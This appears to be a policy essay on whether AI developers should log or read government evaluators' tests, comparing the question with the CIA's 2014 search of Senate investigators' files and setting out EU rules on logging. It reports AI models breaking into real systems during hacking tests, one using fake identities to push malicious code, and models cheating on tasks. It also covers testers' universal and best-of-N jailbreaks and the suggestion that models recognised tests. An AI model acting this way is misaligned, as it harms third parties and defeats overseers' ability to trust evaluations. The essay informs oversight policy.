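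Still, a developer can look for intruders and malicious software without keeping the text of a test, and another part of the code restricts keeping it. The code's rules on serious incidents give a better reason to keep the text. If a signatory learns that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, it has five days to send the AI Office a first report. The final report must analyse the cause, including the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them, and the signatory must keep the documentation for at least five years. Samwald and colleagues warn that such information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a developer learns of an incident, and they want developers to have ways of tracking it beforehand.

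If a government test caused such a breach, a developer that had deleted everything the tester sent could not write this analysis alone. Under the code, however, signatories report to the best of their knowledge and note any information they do not yet have.

### The tests that went wrong in 2026

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed the records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs. It began on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which its own models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest case to April.

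Each model's exercise was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment. In the most serious case, a model obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, malicious software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems. The affected organisations had not noticed the activity.

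Without stored transcripts, Anthropic might never have learned of these break-ins. But some of the transcripts had existed since April and prevented nothing, because nobody had noticed what was in them. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A month later it added that it had generally run automated reviews only after the fact, on a sample of test transcripts. The incidents therefore support reading logs as well as keeping them, and an overseer has most reason to fear having its logs read. However, these were Anthropic's own tests, so the logs did not expose a government tester's work.

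The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar failure in the same month, during tests of the kind an overseer might want to keep private. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. It had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' safety classifiers for hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

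The institute's own security team discovered the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute's account does not mention a warning from either developer.

The developers could in principle have noticed first, since the models' commands came from their servers and the misconduct had begun up to three days earlier. But the classifiers that normally screen for hacking were off. Anthropic has also said that outside evaluations run under zero data retention. If that applied here, Anthropic would have had no text of its own to search afterwards.

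A developer watching live would also have had difficulty telling an attack on a real company from one on an invented company, because the model is supposed to attack things in a hacking test and the two can look much alike. In one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the invented company even had the same name as a real website. A monitor needs to know which targets and actions the test allows, so a developer that wanted to catch attacks on real companies itself would probably have to ask testers for more information about their tests than it gets now.

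Anthropic asked the testers to do the monitoring. It paused external hacking tests of unreleased models and, before resuming them, asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic says evaluators should continuously monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, using a monitor that has been given the limits of the exercise. If a run goes outside those limits, the monitor should end it and alert a person. AISI is introducing its own real-time monitoring. Anthropic may still monitor the tests too, but its request weakens the claim that a system's owner must be the one to monitor it.

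Records also helped explain what had gone wrong. In some of the institute's runs, the instructions put part of the network off limits even though the intended solution required it. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A developer that saw only the model's commands could have blamed the model alone and missed the fault in the test.

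Anthropic later examined records from other runs and found more harmful behaviour, none of which is known to have compromised a real system. The institute had said in August that it was working with both developers on the investigation, so it may have supplied these records. If so, the diagnosis depended on the tester's cooperation and did not require the developer to keep a log.

On 23 October the institute and Anthropic published separate analyses. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models behaved much better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggested improved training may have contributed, while the institute could not rule out that the newer models had recognised a test. Anthropic has a commercial interest in its explanation, so it helps that another organisation had enough evidence to question it. Stored records can also let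 outsiders check a developer's account of its own tests. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts for an independent investigation of the July break-ins, including some transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

In the incidents that Anthropic and the institute reported in the summer of 2026, models misbehaved while authorised people were using them. None of the incidents involved stolen weights or a hijacked tester account, though both dangers are plausible.

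### Consent to recording and consent to reading

The login banner is the weakest part of the case for the CIA's search. The CIA's own Accountability Board wrote that the staff had consented to access for some purposes, "not to include the examination of SSCI work product". The Board counted the five e-mails in the Cyber Blue Team's report as work product, so the banner did not authorise anyone to read them.

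The Board also cited the Wiretap Act's exemption for some interceptions of a "computer trespasser", noting that the officers were investigating suspected access to highly classified information. This argument assumes that the staff were trespassers. The officers had not established that, and the Inspector General later found no factual basis for it.

The staff may also not have known the extent of the monitoring, as the Board conceded. The CIA redacted the description of the capability that the Board had in mind. The acting general counsel said the staff had been briefed on what the system could record, but the Board could not confirm this. The Inspector General's office never found signed non-disclosure agreements that would have shown the staff knew and accepted the security terms. Even staff who knew that the CIA kept records could hardly have guessed that it could reconstruct an e-mail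 years later.

The banner was also a poor fit for Senate staff. It was the CIA's standard notice, and it warned of "discipline by the Agency", although the staff did not work for the CIA. It described all information on the system as government property, but the staff's notes and drafts belonged to the committee. The staff also could not realistically refuse its terms, since they had no other way to read the documents.

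The CIA's duty to protect secrets is a good reason to record who opens, prints or copies a secret document, but a much weaker reason to read e-mails between the people investigating the agency. The messages may have helped the Cyber Blue Team trace how the drafts had spread, but an investigator could justify reading almost anything on those grounds. The Board recognised that promising to leave work product alone conflicted with securing the network by recording nearly everything on it.

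The Board's main recommendation was that the parties to any future shared network sign an agreement covering ownership, monitoring, incident reporting and accountability. It also recommended that officials review such networks every quarter and that the CIA avoid giving one officer both operational control and oversight of a system. The CIA could follow all of this advice and still record everything, but signed terms could settle in advance who may read the records and for what purpose. The system's owner would then not have to decide this alone when it suspected its overseers.

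## The view that the overseen must not watch

David Buckley, the CIA's Inspector General, thought the agency and the Senate committee had agreed in 2009 on who could enter the committee's drive and for what purpose. Senator Feinstein had taken the same position in March 2014. She also argued that the search might have violated the Constitution, an objection that does not depend on that agreement. If either was right, an institution should not read the files of the people investigating it, even on its own computers. Two EU documents now contain similar rules for tests of AI models.

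### What the 2009 letters allowed

The CIA Office of Inspector General acknowledged that nobody had signed a memorandum and inferred the terms from the letters between Panetta and Feinstein. Its finding depends mostly on why the staff used their access. Buckley thought the three IT staff acted improperly because the letters let administrators onto the committee's drives only to run the network, and the staff used their access to look for documents on a lawyer's orders. One of the lawyers had "unilaterally concluded" that the law permitted the search. Buckley evidently did not think that the standard monitoring notice at login overrode the more specific understanding in the letters.

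The letters support Buckley better on the purpose of access than on who could have it. In his reply, Panetta had allowed CIA staff other than IT administrators to access the network. But every task he listed served the committee's review, and none involved investigating the committee's staff.

Panetta introduced his list with "for example", so it was open to additions. But he also wrote that any remaining security concerns "can be resolved through our respective staffs", which suggests the two sides would deal with a problem together. The committee's letter barred technicians from sharing what they saw "except as otherwise authorized by the Committee", so a CIA lawyer who suspected a breach could have asked the committee for authorisation.

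The CIA's Accountability Board accepted that there was a "general working agreement" on daily operations, but not on what should happen after a suspected security incident. The dispute is therefore about a situation the letters did not cover. If each side kept its usual powers in that situation, the CIA had nearly all of them, because it owned the network. The committee's protection would then have ended as soon as the CIA became suspicious, which is when the committee most needed it. Buckley's reading better explains why the committee asked for a separate drive, even if the letters were not a binding contract.

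The CIA itself sometimes treated the terms as agreed. In a letter of 27 January (CIA, 2014), Brennan referred to "the agreement governing" the staff's use of the network and promised Feinstein a copy of the "agreed-upon Standard Operating Procedures". He was arguing that the staff might have gone beyond what the two branches had agreed to share. If he meant the undated procedures that Buckley later attached to his report, he was relying on a document that also gave the committee exclusive control of its work product.

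After Buckley reported, a CIA spokesman said Buckley had concluded that some employees had acted in a way "inconsistent with the common understanding", according to PBS. Brennan's staff drafted an apology in similar words, including an admission that the investigation had "found support" for Feinstein's concern, but Brennan neither signed nor sent it, VICE News reported. Four days later he sent the two senators a different letter. The CIA later published a statement on the Board's findings, denying that there had been any "clear common understanding" of how to investigate a breach.

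### Feinstein's constitutional argument

The US Constitution separates the powers of Congress, the president and the courts so that each can check the others. The CIA answers to the president, and the committee is part of Congress. Feinstein argued that the search might have undermined the framework for congressional oversight. She told the Senate that the outcome would show whether its work "can be thwarted by those we oversee". Her argument holds even though the CIA owned the computers, because the CIA had insisted on keeping the documents at its own site. She made a similar point about the CIA's withdrawal of documents in 2010, which would not have been possible if the committee had worked in Senate offices.

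She also disputed that there had been any breach to investigate. The Senate's legal counsel had confirmed to the committee that Congress does not recognise claims of privilege over documents that an agency provides for oversight. She also did not think privilege markings should have stopped the staff from reading the Panetta Review, since the CIA's official response to the committee's study, which Brennan had given her in person, was itself labelled "deliberative process, privileged document". This is a good answer to the claim that the staff should have recognised the drafts as forbidden, but a weaker one to the suspicion that they had got the drafts through a fault in the search tool. It assumes that the CIA had provided the drafts, and neither side had established how the staff came to have them.

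Feinstein said the CIA might have broken several other laws, including the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable government searches. She also cited Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence work, which she described as prohibiting the CIA from conducting searches or surveillance inside the country. The Justice Department decided not to investigate, so no prosecution tested these claims. The login notice would have made the Fourth Amendment claim harder to prove, because the notice stated that staff had no expectation of privacy.

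Her most specific constitutional claim concerned the Speech or Debate Clause, under which members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other place" for what they say in either house. The clause is meant to let legislators work without fear of intimidation by the executive or the courts. Two days after her speech, the Congressional Research Service examined how it might apply. *Who's Overseeing Whom?* (2014) explains that the clause covers "legislative acts", including congressional investigations, and in some cases protects staff as well as members. It shields them from lawsuits and prosecution over those acts, and prevents anyone from forcing them to testify about the acts or using evidence of them in court.

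Two federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether the clause also stops the executive from looking at legislative material. In *United States v. Rayburn House Office Building*, FBI agents with a warrant searched the office of Representative William Jefferson in a bribery case. The District of Columbia Circuit held that the agents violated the clause by reviewing privileged material without his consent, before he had a chance to identify it. The judges reasoned that such disclosure could "chill the exchange of views" among legislators. In *United States v. Renzi*, another bribery case, the Ninth Circuit rejected that reasoning. It held that legislators can keep such material from investigators only when the conduct under investigation is itself a legislative act, which bribery is not.

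The *Rayburn* decision gives Feinstein a strong argument. The CIA searched a drive that held the staff's notes and drafts without giving anyone on the committee a chance to object first, and, unlike the FBI in *Rayburn*, it had no warrant. Under *Renzi*, whether the clause applies depends on how one describes the CIA's purpose. It would apply if the CIA was investigating how the committee had conducted its inquiry, but might not if the CIA was investigating a possible violation of the rules on classified information, as the agency maintained. The Congressional Research Service added that either protection would probably matter only if a legal proceeding followed. Even if the clause applied, then, it might give the committee no way to stop an agency that looked at its files and never went to court.

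### Intimidation and the limits of restraint

The CIA tried to start a legal proceeding when its acting general counsel reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department. Feinstein said this left the staff "threatened with legal jeopardy".

The danger would remain even if he had acted in good faith. An agency that records the work of the people investigating it will sometimes find something that looks suspicious, and its duty to report possible crimes can then expose those investigators to a criminal inquiry. Nobody else in the dispute had comparable records of the CIA lawyers' work.

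There is less evidence that being watched made the staff timid. They worked under a monitoring notice for years and still wrote a study that was highly critical of the CIA. The agency's ability to remove documents affected their behavior more clearly. Feinstein said the staff took part of the Panetta Review to the Senate partly because copies had disappeared from their system, and she also cited the CIA's destruction of its interrogation videotapes. The staff bypassed the CIA's usual check when they took the document, so the agency's control of the network reduced some of the security it was meant to provide.

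The events of January 2014 are also evidence that an institution's promise to use its records sparingly may not last. The CIA lawyer had limited the first analysts to one folder, but the review by the office that replaced them included a search of all the majority staff's e-mails. The CIA's Accountability Board called that review "benign in intent" and blamed miscommunication. If that is right, it strengthens the case for a ban on keeping such records, because the lawyer's caution did not bind the next official who had a reason to look.

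### The EU code's rule on storing tests

None of Buckley's main findings faulted the CIA for collecting monitoring data. But in Appendix 3.5 of the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice, by Samwald and colleagues, developers who sign the code commit not to undermine outside tests by "storing and/or analysing inputs and/or outputs from test runs" without the evaluators' express permission. Storing test data can therefore break the commitment even if nobody reads it.

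A safety classifier analyses every request it screens, so a signatory would probably need the evaluator's permission to run one on a test, even if the classifier stored nothing. The commitment covers only what the evaluator sends and what the model returns, so the developer can still keep metadata.

The code makes the evaluators' right to adequate access subject to one of its security measures, but the sentence on storing and analysing has no such exception. A developer therefore has to ask permission even to record how an evaluator uses the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, which the same appendix entitles evaluators to use where appropriate.

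Requiring express permission reverses the arrangement on RDINet, where Senate staff had to accept a login notice written by the CIA before they could do their work. But the code does not prohibit a developer from asking for permission in the contract that grants access. An evaluator with little time and no other access to the model might find that request as hard to refuse as the Senate staff found the login notice.

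The commitment protects the independent evaluators who help signatories assess the systemic risks of their most capable models. A signatory does not need them if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it fails to find anyone qualified after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. Evaluators need expertise in the risk and adequate information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they receive.

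The code does not specifically cover voluntary tests by CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute. A signatory that used one of these tests to meet its commitment to outside evaluation would arguably owe the institute the same protection. Otherwise, the institutes have to negotiate for that protection.

The code also sets no penalties of its own. Developers use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, although Samwald and colleagues note that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory that secretly stored a test would weaken its claim to comply, but any fine would have to be imposed under the Act.

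### The Commission's power to have logging switched off

When the Commission evaluates a model itself, a binding rule lets it require the provider to disable "any logging measures that could track or record the Commission's ..." to the model. The rule is Article 2(3) of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). An implementing regulation sets out in detail how a law will work. The Commission adopted this one on 20 July 2026, and it entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission had gained the power to demand access eight days before the regulation took effect.

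The rule applies to any provider of a general-purpose model that the Commission evaluates under the Act, whether or not the provider has signed the code. It presumably also covers independent experts, since they test models on the Commission's behalf. It does not cover CAISI or the British institute, which have no powers under the Act.

Under the regulation, the Commission "may require" a provider to disable logging, so a provider can keep logging until the Commission tells it to stop. To keep a whole test out of the provider's records, the Commission would have to give that order before sending the first request. Under the code, by contrast, a signatory may not store a test until the evaluator agrees.

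The Commission can require this only "to the extent necessary" to ensure the integrity and confidentiality of its evaluation. A provider could argue that a record of logins alone threatens neither and helps it detect a stolen account. The Commission could answer that even the timing of its logins reveals something about its work. The regulation does not define what is necessary, but its wording is broad enough to include metadata because it covers measures that track access as well as measures that record content. It also covers any measure that "could" track or record, so the Commission need not show that the provider is using one to monitor it.

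The Commission's March 2026 draft was stronger in one respect, because it would have let the Commission require providers "to disable and remove" logging measures. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* quoted that wording, and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* described the clause in the same terms. The final text has only "disable", and the regulation's preamble does not explain the change. A provider can therefore leave the software installed and switch it back on after the evaluation, which takes less work than removing it but makes it easier to resume logging too soon. Neither version expressly requires a provider to delete records it has already made.

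The public could comment on the draft from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The Future of Life Institute (2026) supported the Commission's broad powers of access, but industry groups were more critical. CCIA Europe's *Consultation Response* (2026) called for "significant improvements" to the draft, and BSA (2026), which represents software companies, raised concerns about how far the access powers went.

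PPC Land reported that early feedback signalled concern about the logging clause, but the objection it quoted was about access. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, had complained that access equal to that of a provider's employees would be "inconsistent" because it depends on the provider. This complaint is not evidence that companies opposed the logging clause, and it does not explain why the Commission dropped "and remove". The Commission kept employee-level access in the final text, but raised the minimum time for providers to answer preliminary findings against them from 14 days to 21.

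The AI Act has no separate penalty for leaving a log running, but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that fails to give the access it has requested. The decision requesting access must specify the conditions. If one condition were that logging be disabled, a provider that kept its logs on would probably be failing to give access on the required terms. The Commission has five years from the end of a continuing violation to impose a fine, and it can restart that period by taking further steps in its investigation. A provider could face a fine for a log that the Commission discovered years later. Neither the Act nor the code explains how an evaluator could confirm that logging has stopped.

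### Who would watch the testers

Unwatched testers could make serious mistakes, leak trade secrets or misuse a model whose safeguards are off. The Senate staff could have mishandled secrets too, and CIA monitoring did catch two of them breaking the rules. But someone other than the institution they examine can hold overseers to account. The Speech or Debate Clause already works this way. The Congressional Research Service points out that it bars questioning members only outside Congress, and that they remain accountable to their own house.

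The European Commission gives itself a similar role over the experts it appoints. They must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain adequate security. In judging their independence, the Commission considers any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the expert fails to protect confidential information or is no longer independent. The provider can therefore raise a problem without a record of the expert's questions, although it will have less evidence if it complains about how the expert ran the test.

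Another body can hold testers to account only if it knows what they did. The Senate committee had no records of its own from RDINet, so it could not easily have investigated its staff without the CIA's help. The UK AI Security Institute had its own monitoring in July 2026, but it took up to three days to discover its test models' attacks on real targets. A ban on logging by developers therefore works best when the testers, or a third party, keep good records and check them promptly. The EU regulation lets the Commission switch off the provider's logs but does not require the Commission or its experts to keep their own.

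A provider can see some of the evidence if the Commission moves to fine it. After receiving the preliminary findings, it is entitled to the documents they mention, with confidential parts removed. A small group of outside lawyers and technical experts can read far more of the file on its behalf, usually without redactions, but they can share what they read only with people who have signed the terms of disclosure. They can therefore look for errors in a test without giving the company the full set of questions. The right to see the file does not cover the Commission's internal documents, which may include its plans for the test. It also begins only once there are preliminary findings, so a provider whose evaluation ends without them cannot check the testers' work this way.

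## The view that testers should show developers their methods

The EU's rules on logging can keep a developer from learning how evaluators test its model. By contrast, in 2025 the American and British testing institutes told OpenAI and Anthropic how they had broken the companies' safeguards, and the companies used the details to repair them.

Sharing methods with developers makes sense if government testing is meant to make models safer, since developers can hardly fix weaknesses they cannot find. Both governments have described this as one purpose of the work. When the US institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, NIST announced plans to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. According to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), President Trump's AI plan directed CAISI to work with American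 developers to protect the private sector from security risks. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* lists two purposes, informing governments about AI's risks and helping developers strengthen their systems. Neither institute has argued that testers should disclose everything, but their joint work with the two companies involved a great deal of disclosure.

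### Joint testing in 2025

In July 2025 CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI had early access, which helped it understand how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown flaws. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

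CAISI first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then developed a complete attack that worked about half the time and reported it immediately. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This example shows why a developer would want the method as well as the finding. Given only a list of the two flaws, OpenAI might have thought them unimportant, as CAISI first had. The working attack showed that the repair was urgent.

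The British institute's work with OpenAI lasted longer. From May 2025, the institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, looking for universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak gets a model to give help that it should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and models with some guardrails removed. It also let the institute read the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations.

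The two teams met about once a week through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response, and the institute attacked them again. Some repairs closed gaps in the product's configuration that let harmful material pass without triggering moderation. For others, OpenAI retrained its safety classifiers or changed how it enforced its policies. OpenAI did not publish how long these repairs took.

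Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which it uses against jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers also received details of how the safeguards were built, a record of known weaknesses and direct access to the classifiers' scores. The teams were in contact every day during critical phases.

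The testers found weaknesses before and after Anthropic released the models, and Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses. It restructured its safeguards in response to one attack, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not similar ones. The testers also built a system that improves attacks automatically. When Anthropic published its account, it was still using one of that system's results to strengthen the safeguards. Anthropic gave no repair times either.

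Nearly all the evidence that this work made the models safer comes from the two companies. NIST and the British institute both confirmed the collaboration but referred readers to the companies' posts for details. OpenAI reported that the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. It added that, by the end, evading all of them required sophisticated techniques, and developing such an attack set off many warnings. The institute called the work successful in its own notice but gave no measurement.

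### Testing before two releases in 2026

Two of OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, describe later work with the British institute on safeguards against hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, reports that the institute needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious request OpenAI had provided for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify that the final ones worked because the version it was given to check had a configuration problem.

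For GPT-5.6, released in July, the institute and OpenAI again worked in rounds. In every round up to the release, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours, that appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Four private testing groups also attacked the safeguards from 3 June, and OpenAI said it had dealt with all their findings before launch.

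These results suggest that a developer can fix everything a tester reports and still have a system that the same tester can break again in an afternoon. They do not show that the 2025 repairs failed, since those concerned biological misuse and earlier models. The institute also had inside information that an ordinary attacker would lack.

### What a developer can do with a method

A developer that has an attack can run it again after each repair. OpenAI did this with the best universal jailbreak from its own automated search. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and after further repairs it solved none. OpenAI could not have measured that improvement without the attack, and a developer would likewise need a government tester's attack to measure repairs against it.

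Knowing the testers' method also helps a developer decide what to repair first. It shows how much an attack depended on help that malicious users would lack, so the developer can better judge the danger. In the 2025 tests, OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, and the British institute knew details of the safeguards that outsiders do not. OpenAI noted that some of the failures the institute found would be much harder for malicious users to discover.

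Testers make mistakes that a developer may notice. For example, a developer that had read the contradictory instructions in the institute's July 2026 hacking exercise could have pointed out the error. Even a sound test can produce a misleading figure. The institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples in its hacking tests, and OpenAI reported that the cheating was particularly pronounced in one task that was impossible to complete. Anyone who knew only the overall figure might overestimate how often the model cheats on tasks it can complete.

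Checking a test does not always require seeing its questions. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what outside evaluations increasingly need to disclose, including the system tested, the tools it could use, the methods used to draw out its abilities and the checks on the results. An evaluator could disclose most of this while keeping its questions private.

Finally, a developer can test a new model with old attacks. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI checked that it resisted jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). The overview does not specify who found them. Such a check can catch an old weakness that has returned, but it cannot reveal a new one. OpenAI also ran new automated attacks.

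### Reporting a finding, handing over a test and capturing it

All these benefits come from information that a tester could give voluntarily. They are weaker reasons for a developer to take the same information from its logs. There are three ways for a developer to learn about a test, and they differ in how much control the tester has:

| | Who chooses | What the developer learns | When |
|---|---|---|---|
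| **Report:** the tester describes a finding | The tester, within any agreement | The weakness, and usually enough detail to reproduce it | When the tester sends the report |
| **Handover:** the tester gives the developer the test | The tester, within any agreement | Questions, instructions and scoring rules, including for parts the model passed | When the tester releases it, which may be after the results |
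| **Capture:** the developer takes the test from its logs | The developer, unless an agreement or law prevents it | What the tester sent and the model returned, including failed attempts, but not the tester's scores | As soon as the test begins |

CAISI's message about ChatGPT Agent was a report, while the British institute came closer to handing over its methods. OpenAI tested its own monitoring system against a set of jailbreaks that the institute had found. OpenAI describes the institute's findings as detailed vulnerability reports, so the institute presumably supplied the attacks itself.

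The case for showing developers the method is strong for tests of safeguards and much weaker for tests of ability. When a tester breaks a safeguard, the attack is most of the finding, and a report without it would be of little use. But if an institute finds that a model can help design a dangerous pathogen, the developer can add safeguards or delay the release without seeing the test questions.

Logs of the tests would give a developer more than either institute chose to report. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help search for the flaws, so OpenAI's servers handled part of the search as well as the attack. A full log could have included failed ideas that CAISI might want to try on another product. It could also have alerted OpenAI sooner, but it would have saved little time, because CAISI reported the attack immediately and OpenAI fixed the flaws in a day.

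Testing a safety classifier requires letting it analyse the attack, and the testers who received Anthropic's classifier scores evidently wanted that analysis. A tester can permit it, as the EU code allows, without letting the developer keep the text.

### Whether a partner can also be the judge

The main objection to sharing methods is that a tester who has shown a developer the test cannot later certify the result. If an institute hands over its attacks and then uses them again on the repaired model, a good result may mean only that the developer has blocked those attacks. Google DeepMind (2026) similarly warns that seeing test questions in advance can inflate a model's scores.

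Independence is also a problem. An institute that has spent months improving a company's safeguards is partly judging its own work when it tests them. If the company grants access voluntarily, the institute may also be reluctant to publish harsh findings, since the company might not invite it back.

The British institute has partly avoided the conflict by declining to certify anything. Under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe", was not a regulator and was not responsible for developers' decisions to release models. But the AI Security Institute's later Frontier AI Trends Report lists both verifying companies' claims and acting as a "constructive partner" to developers among the benefits of independent evaluation. The report says outside evaluations are legitimate because they are independent and free of conflicts of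 interest, but a tester that helped build what it is evaluating can less easily claim to be either.

The conflict could sharpen in the United States. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems and strengthen CAISI to do so. If CAISI's results carried more official weight, it would matter more whether CAISI had coached the developer beforehand. The European Commission can already fine the companies it evaluates, so it has the most reason to keep its tests private.

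The testing of GPT-5.6 is some evidence that one body can both help a developer with its safeguards and find flaws in them. More than a year after the British institute began helping OpenAI with its safeguards, it was still finding new jailbreaks in every round of testing, and OpenAI said publicly that it expected more. A tester that can invent new attacks loses little by showing developers its old ones. The objection to sharing methods is stronger when the test is a fixed set of questions, because replacing them takes time and money.

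Supporters of sharing can reply that a tester should disclose its findings after reaching a verdict and keep some tests secret for later use. The delay would do little harm in a test of ability, but it could do serious harm when a product is already on sale, as ChatGPT Agent was when CAISI attacked it, because users would remain exposed until the tester finished. A sensible rule would be to report flaws in products on sale at once and withhold other findings until the result is final.

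None of the published accounts describes a tester doing both parts of this. In the joint work of 2025 and the tests of GPT-5.6, the institutes shared findings while testing was under way. The British institute was supposed to check GPT-5.5's safeguards after the repairs, but the configuration problem prevented it. The institute's 2024 policy comes closer on secrecy, because it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation while still giving developers feedback, but it did not specify whether the feedback should wait for a final result. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a way of testing models that uses technical and cryptographic safeguards to keep outside testers' prompts confidential, but this does not settle when testers should share what they find.

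An institute could combine the two by reserving some attacks at the start, helping the developer with the others, and using the reserved ones only on the version the developer intends to release.

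## What the record of a test reveals to a developer

An attack that a tester holds in reserve stays secret only until the tester uses it, because it then passes through the developer's servers. The developer's records determine what it can learn from the attack. Deleting the text of a test protects the questions, but account details, request counts and classifier flags may remain, and a developer could infer a lot from them.

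### Before the first question

A tester's account links all of the tester's activity, possibly across several models and years, so a developer could compare this year's test with last year's. Billing data also give a rough measure of a test's size. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI gives its outside assessors credits to pay for their use of its models. The number of credits a tester requests suggests how large a test it plans. If the tester's biology and hacking teams have separate accounts, their spending is weak evidence of which subject matters more to the tester, since a hacking test can cost far more than an equally important set of biology questions.

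Requests for higher quotas or special access reveal more, but the tester makes them knowingly. Google DeepMind adjusts each quota to the partner's needs and the type of evaluation, so the partner presumably has to describe both. The company also switches off the safeguards relevant to the partner's subject, so it must know the subject.

OpenAI shows a model's written reasoning to evaluators who need it. According to the company's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), this helped them identify models that were scheming or deliberately underperforming. A tester who asks for the reasoning is therefore probably looking for deception.

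A developer can also notice what a tester never requests. If a tester never asks to fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples), it is probably not checking whether someone who stole the weights could make the model more dangerous that way. But it may also not have asked because it expected the developer to refuse.

### Timing and volume

UK AISI has published enough about its procedures for a developer to learn something from the timing of its tests. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name in 2025, describes three tiers of testing. The first consists of automated tests that take a few days. Worrying or surprising results lead to a second tier of one to two weeks of partly manual work, and further concerns can lead to a third tier of several weeks of intensive testing by experts.

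A developer that knew this scheme might see steady, machine-paced traffic change to slower, irregular requests during London office hours. It could guess that the first results had worried the institute, perhaps well before the institute reported anything. That guess could easily be wrong, since the institute described the tiers as a work in progress, and a slow second week might only mean that staff were repairing a faulty test.

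### Prompts, answers and tool use

The prompts reveal the test questions, and they can also show what kind of attacker the tester is worried about. UK AISI wrote that if a risk involves an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should reflect that inexperience, and it suggested taking them from recorded conversations with such users. Anyone who read clumsy biology prompts could infer that the tester was studying novices. A reader with the full set could also list the subjects the test left out.

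Pass marks are harder for a developer to find in the record. The institute planned to decide in advance which results would put a model above a threshold, but it does not need to send that decision to the model. A developer could find the scoring rules more easily, because the institute has language models grade many of the answers using instructions written by experts. If a tester used the developer's own model as the grader, those instructions would also pass through the developer's servers.

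A developer that had the questions and answers could hire its own experts to grade the test and estimate the result before the tester reported it. It could work out many of the questions from the answers alone, since models often restate the question when they answer.

Records of tool use reveal the most about hacking tests. In many of the institute's hacking tests, the model has to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, which allows automatic scoring. When the model finds the flag, the flag normally appears in what the tester's system sends back. A developer that had a full log and recognised the flag could count the successes and come close to knowing the score. The log would also contain much of what the model discovered about the mock network.

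A developer might learn less from a log of the tools. The institute writes its tests with Inspect, a software framework it has made public, so a developer can already study how such tests usually work.

### Flags, training files and support messages

A safety classifier's flags show roughly what a request was about, even after the developer has deleted the request. A sequence of flags can also show how an attack developed. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. If the classifier's scores fell steadily and the variations then stopped, the developer might infer that one had worked and look for the weakness, though the tester might equally have given up.

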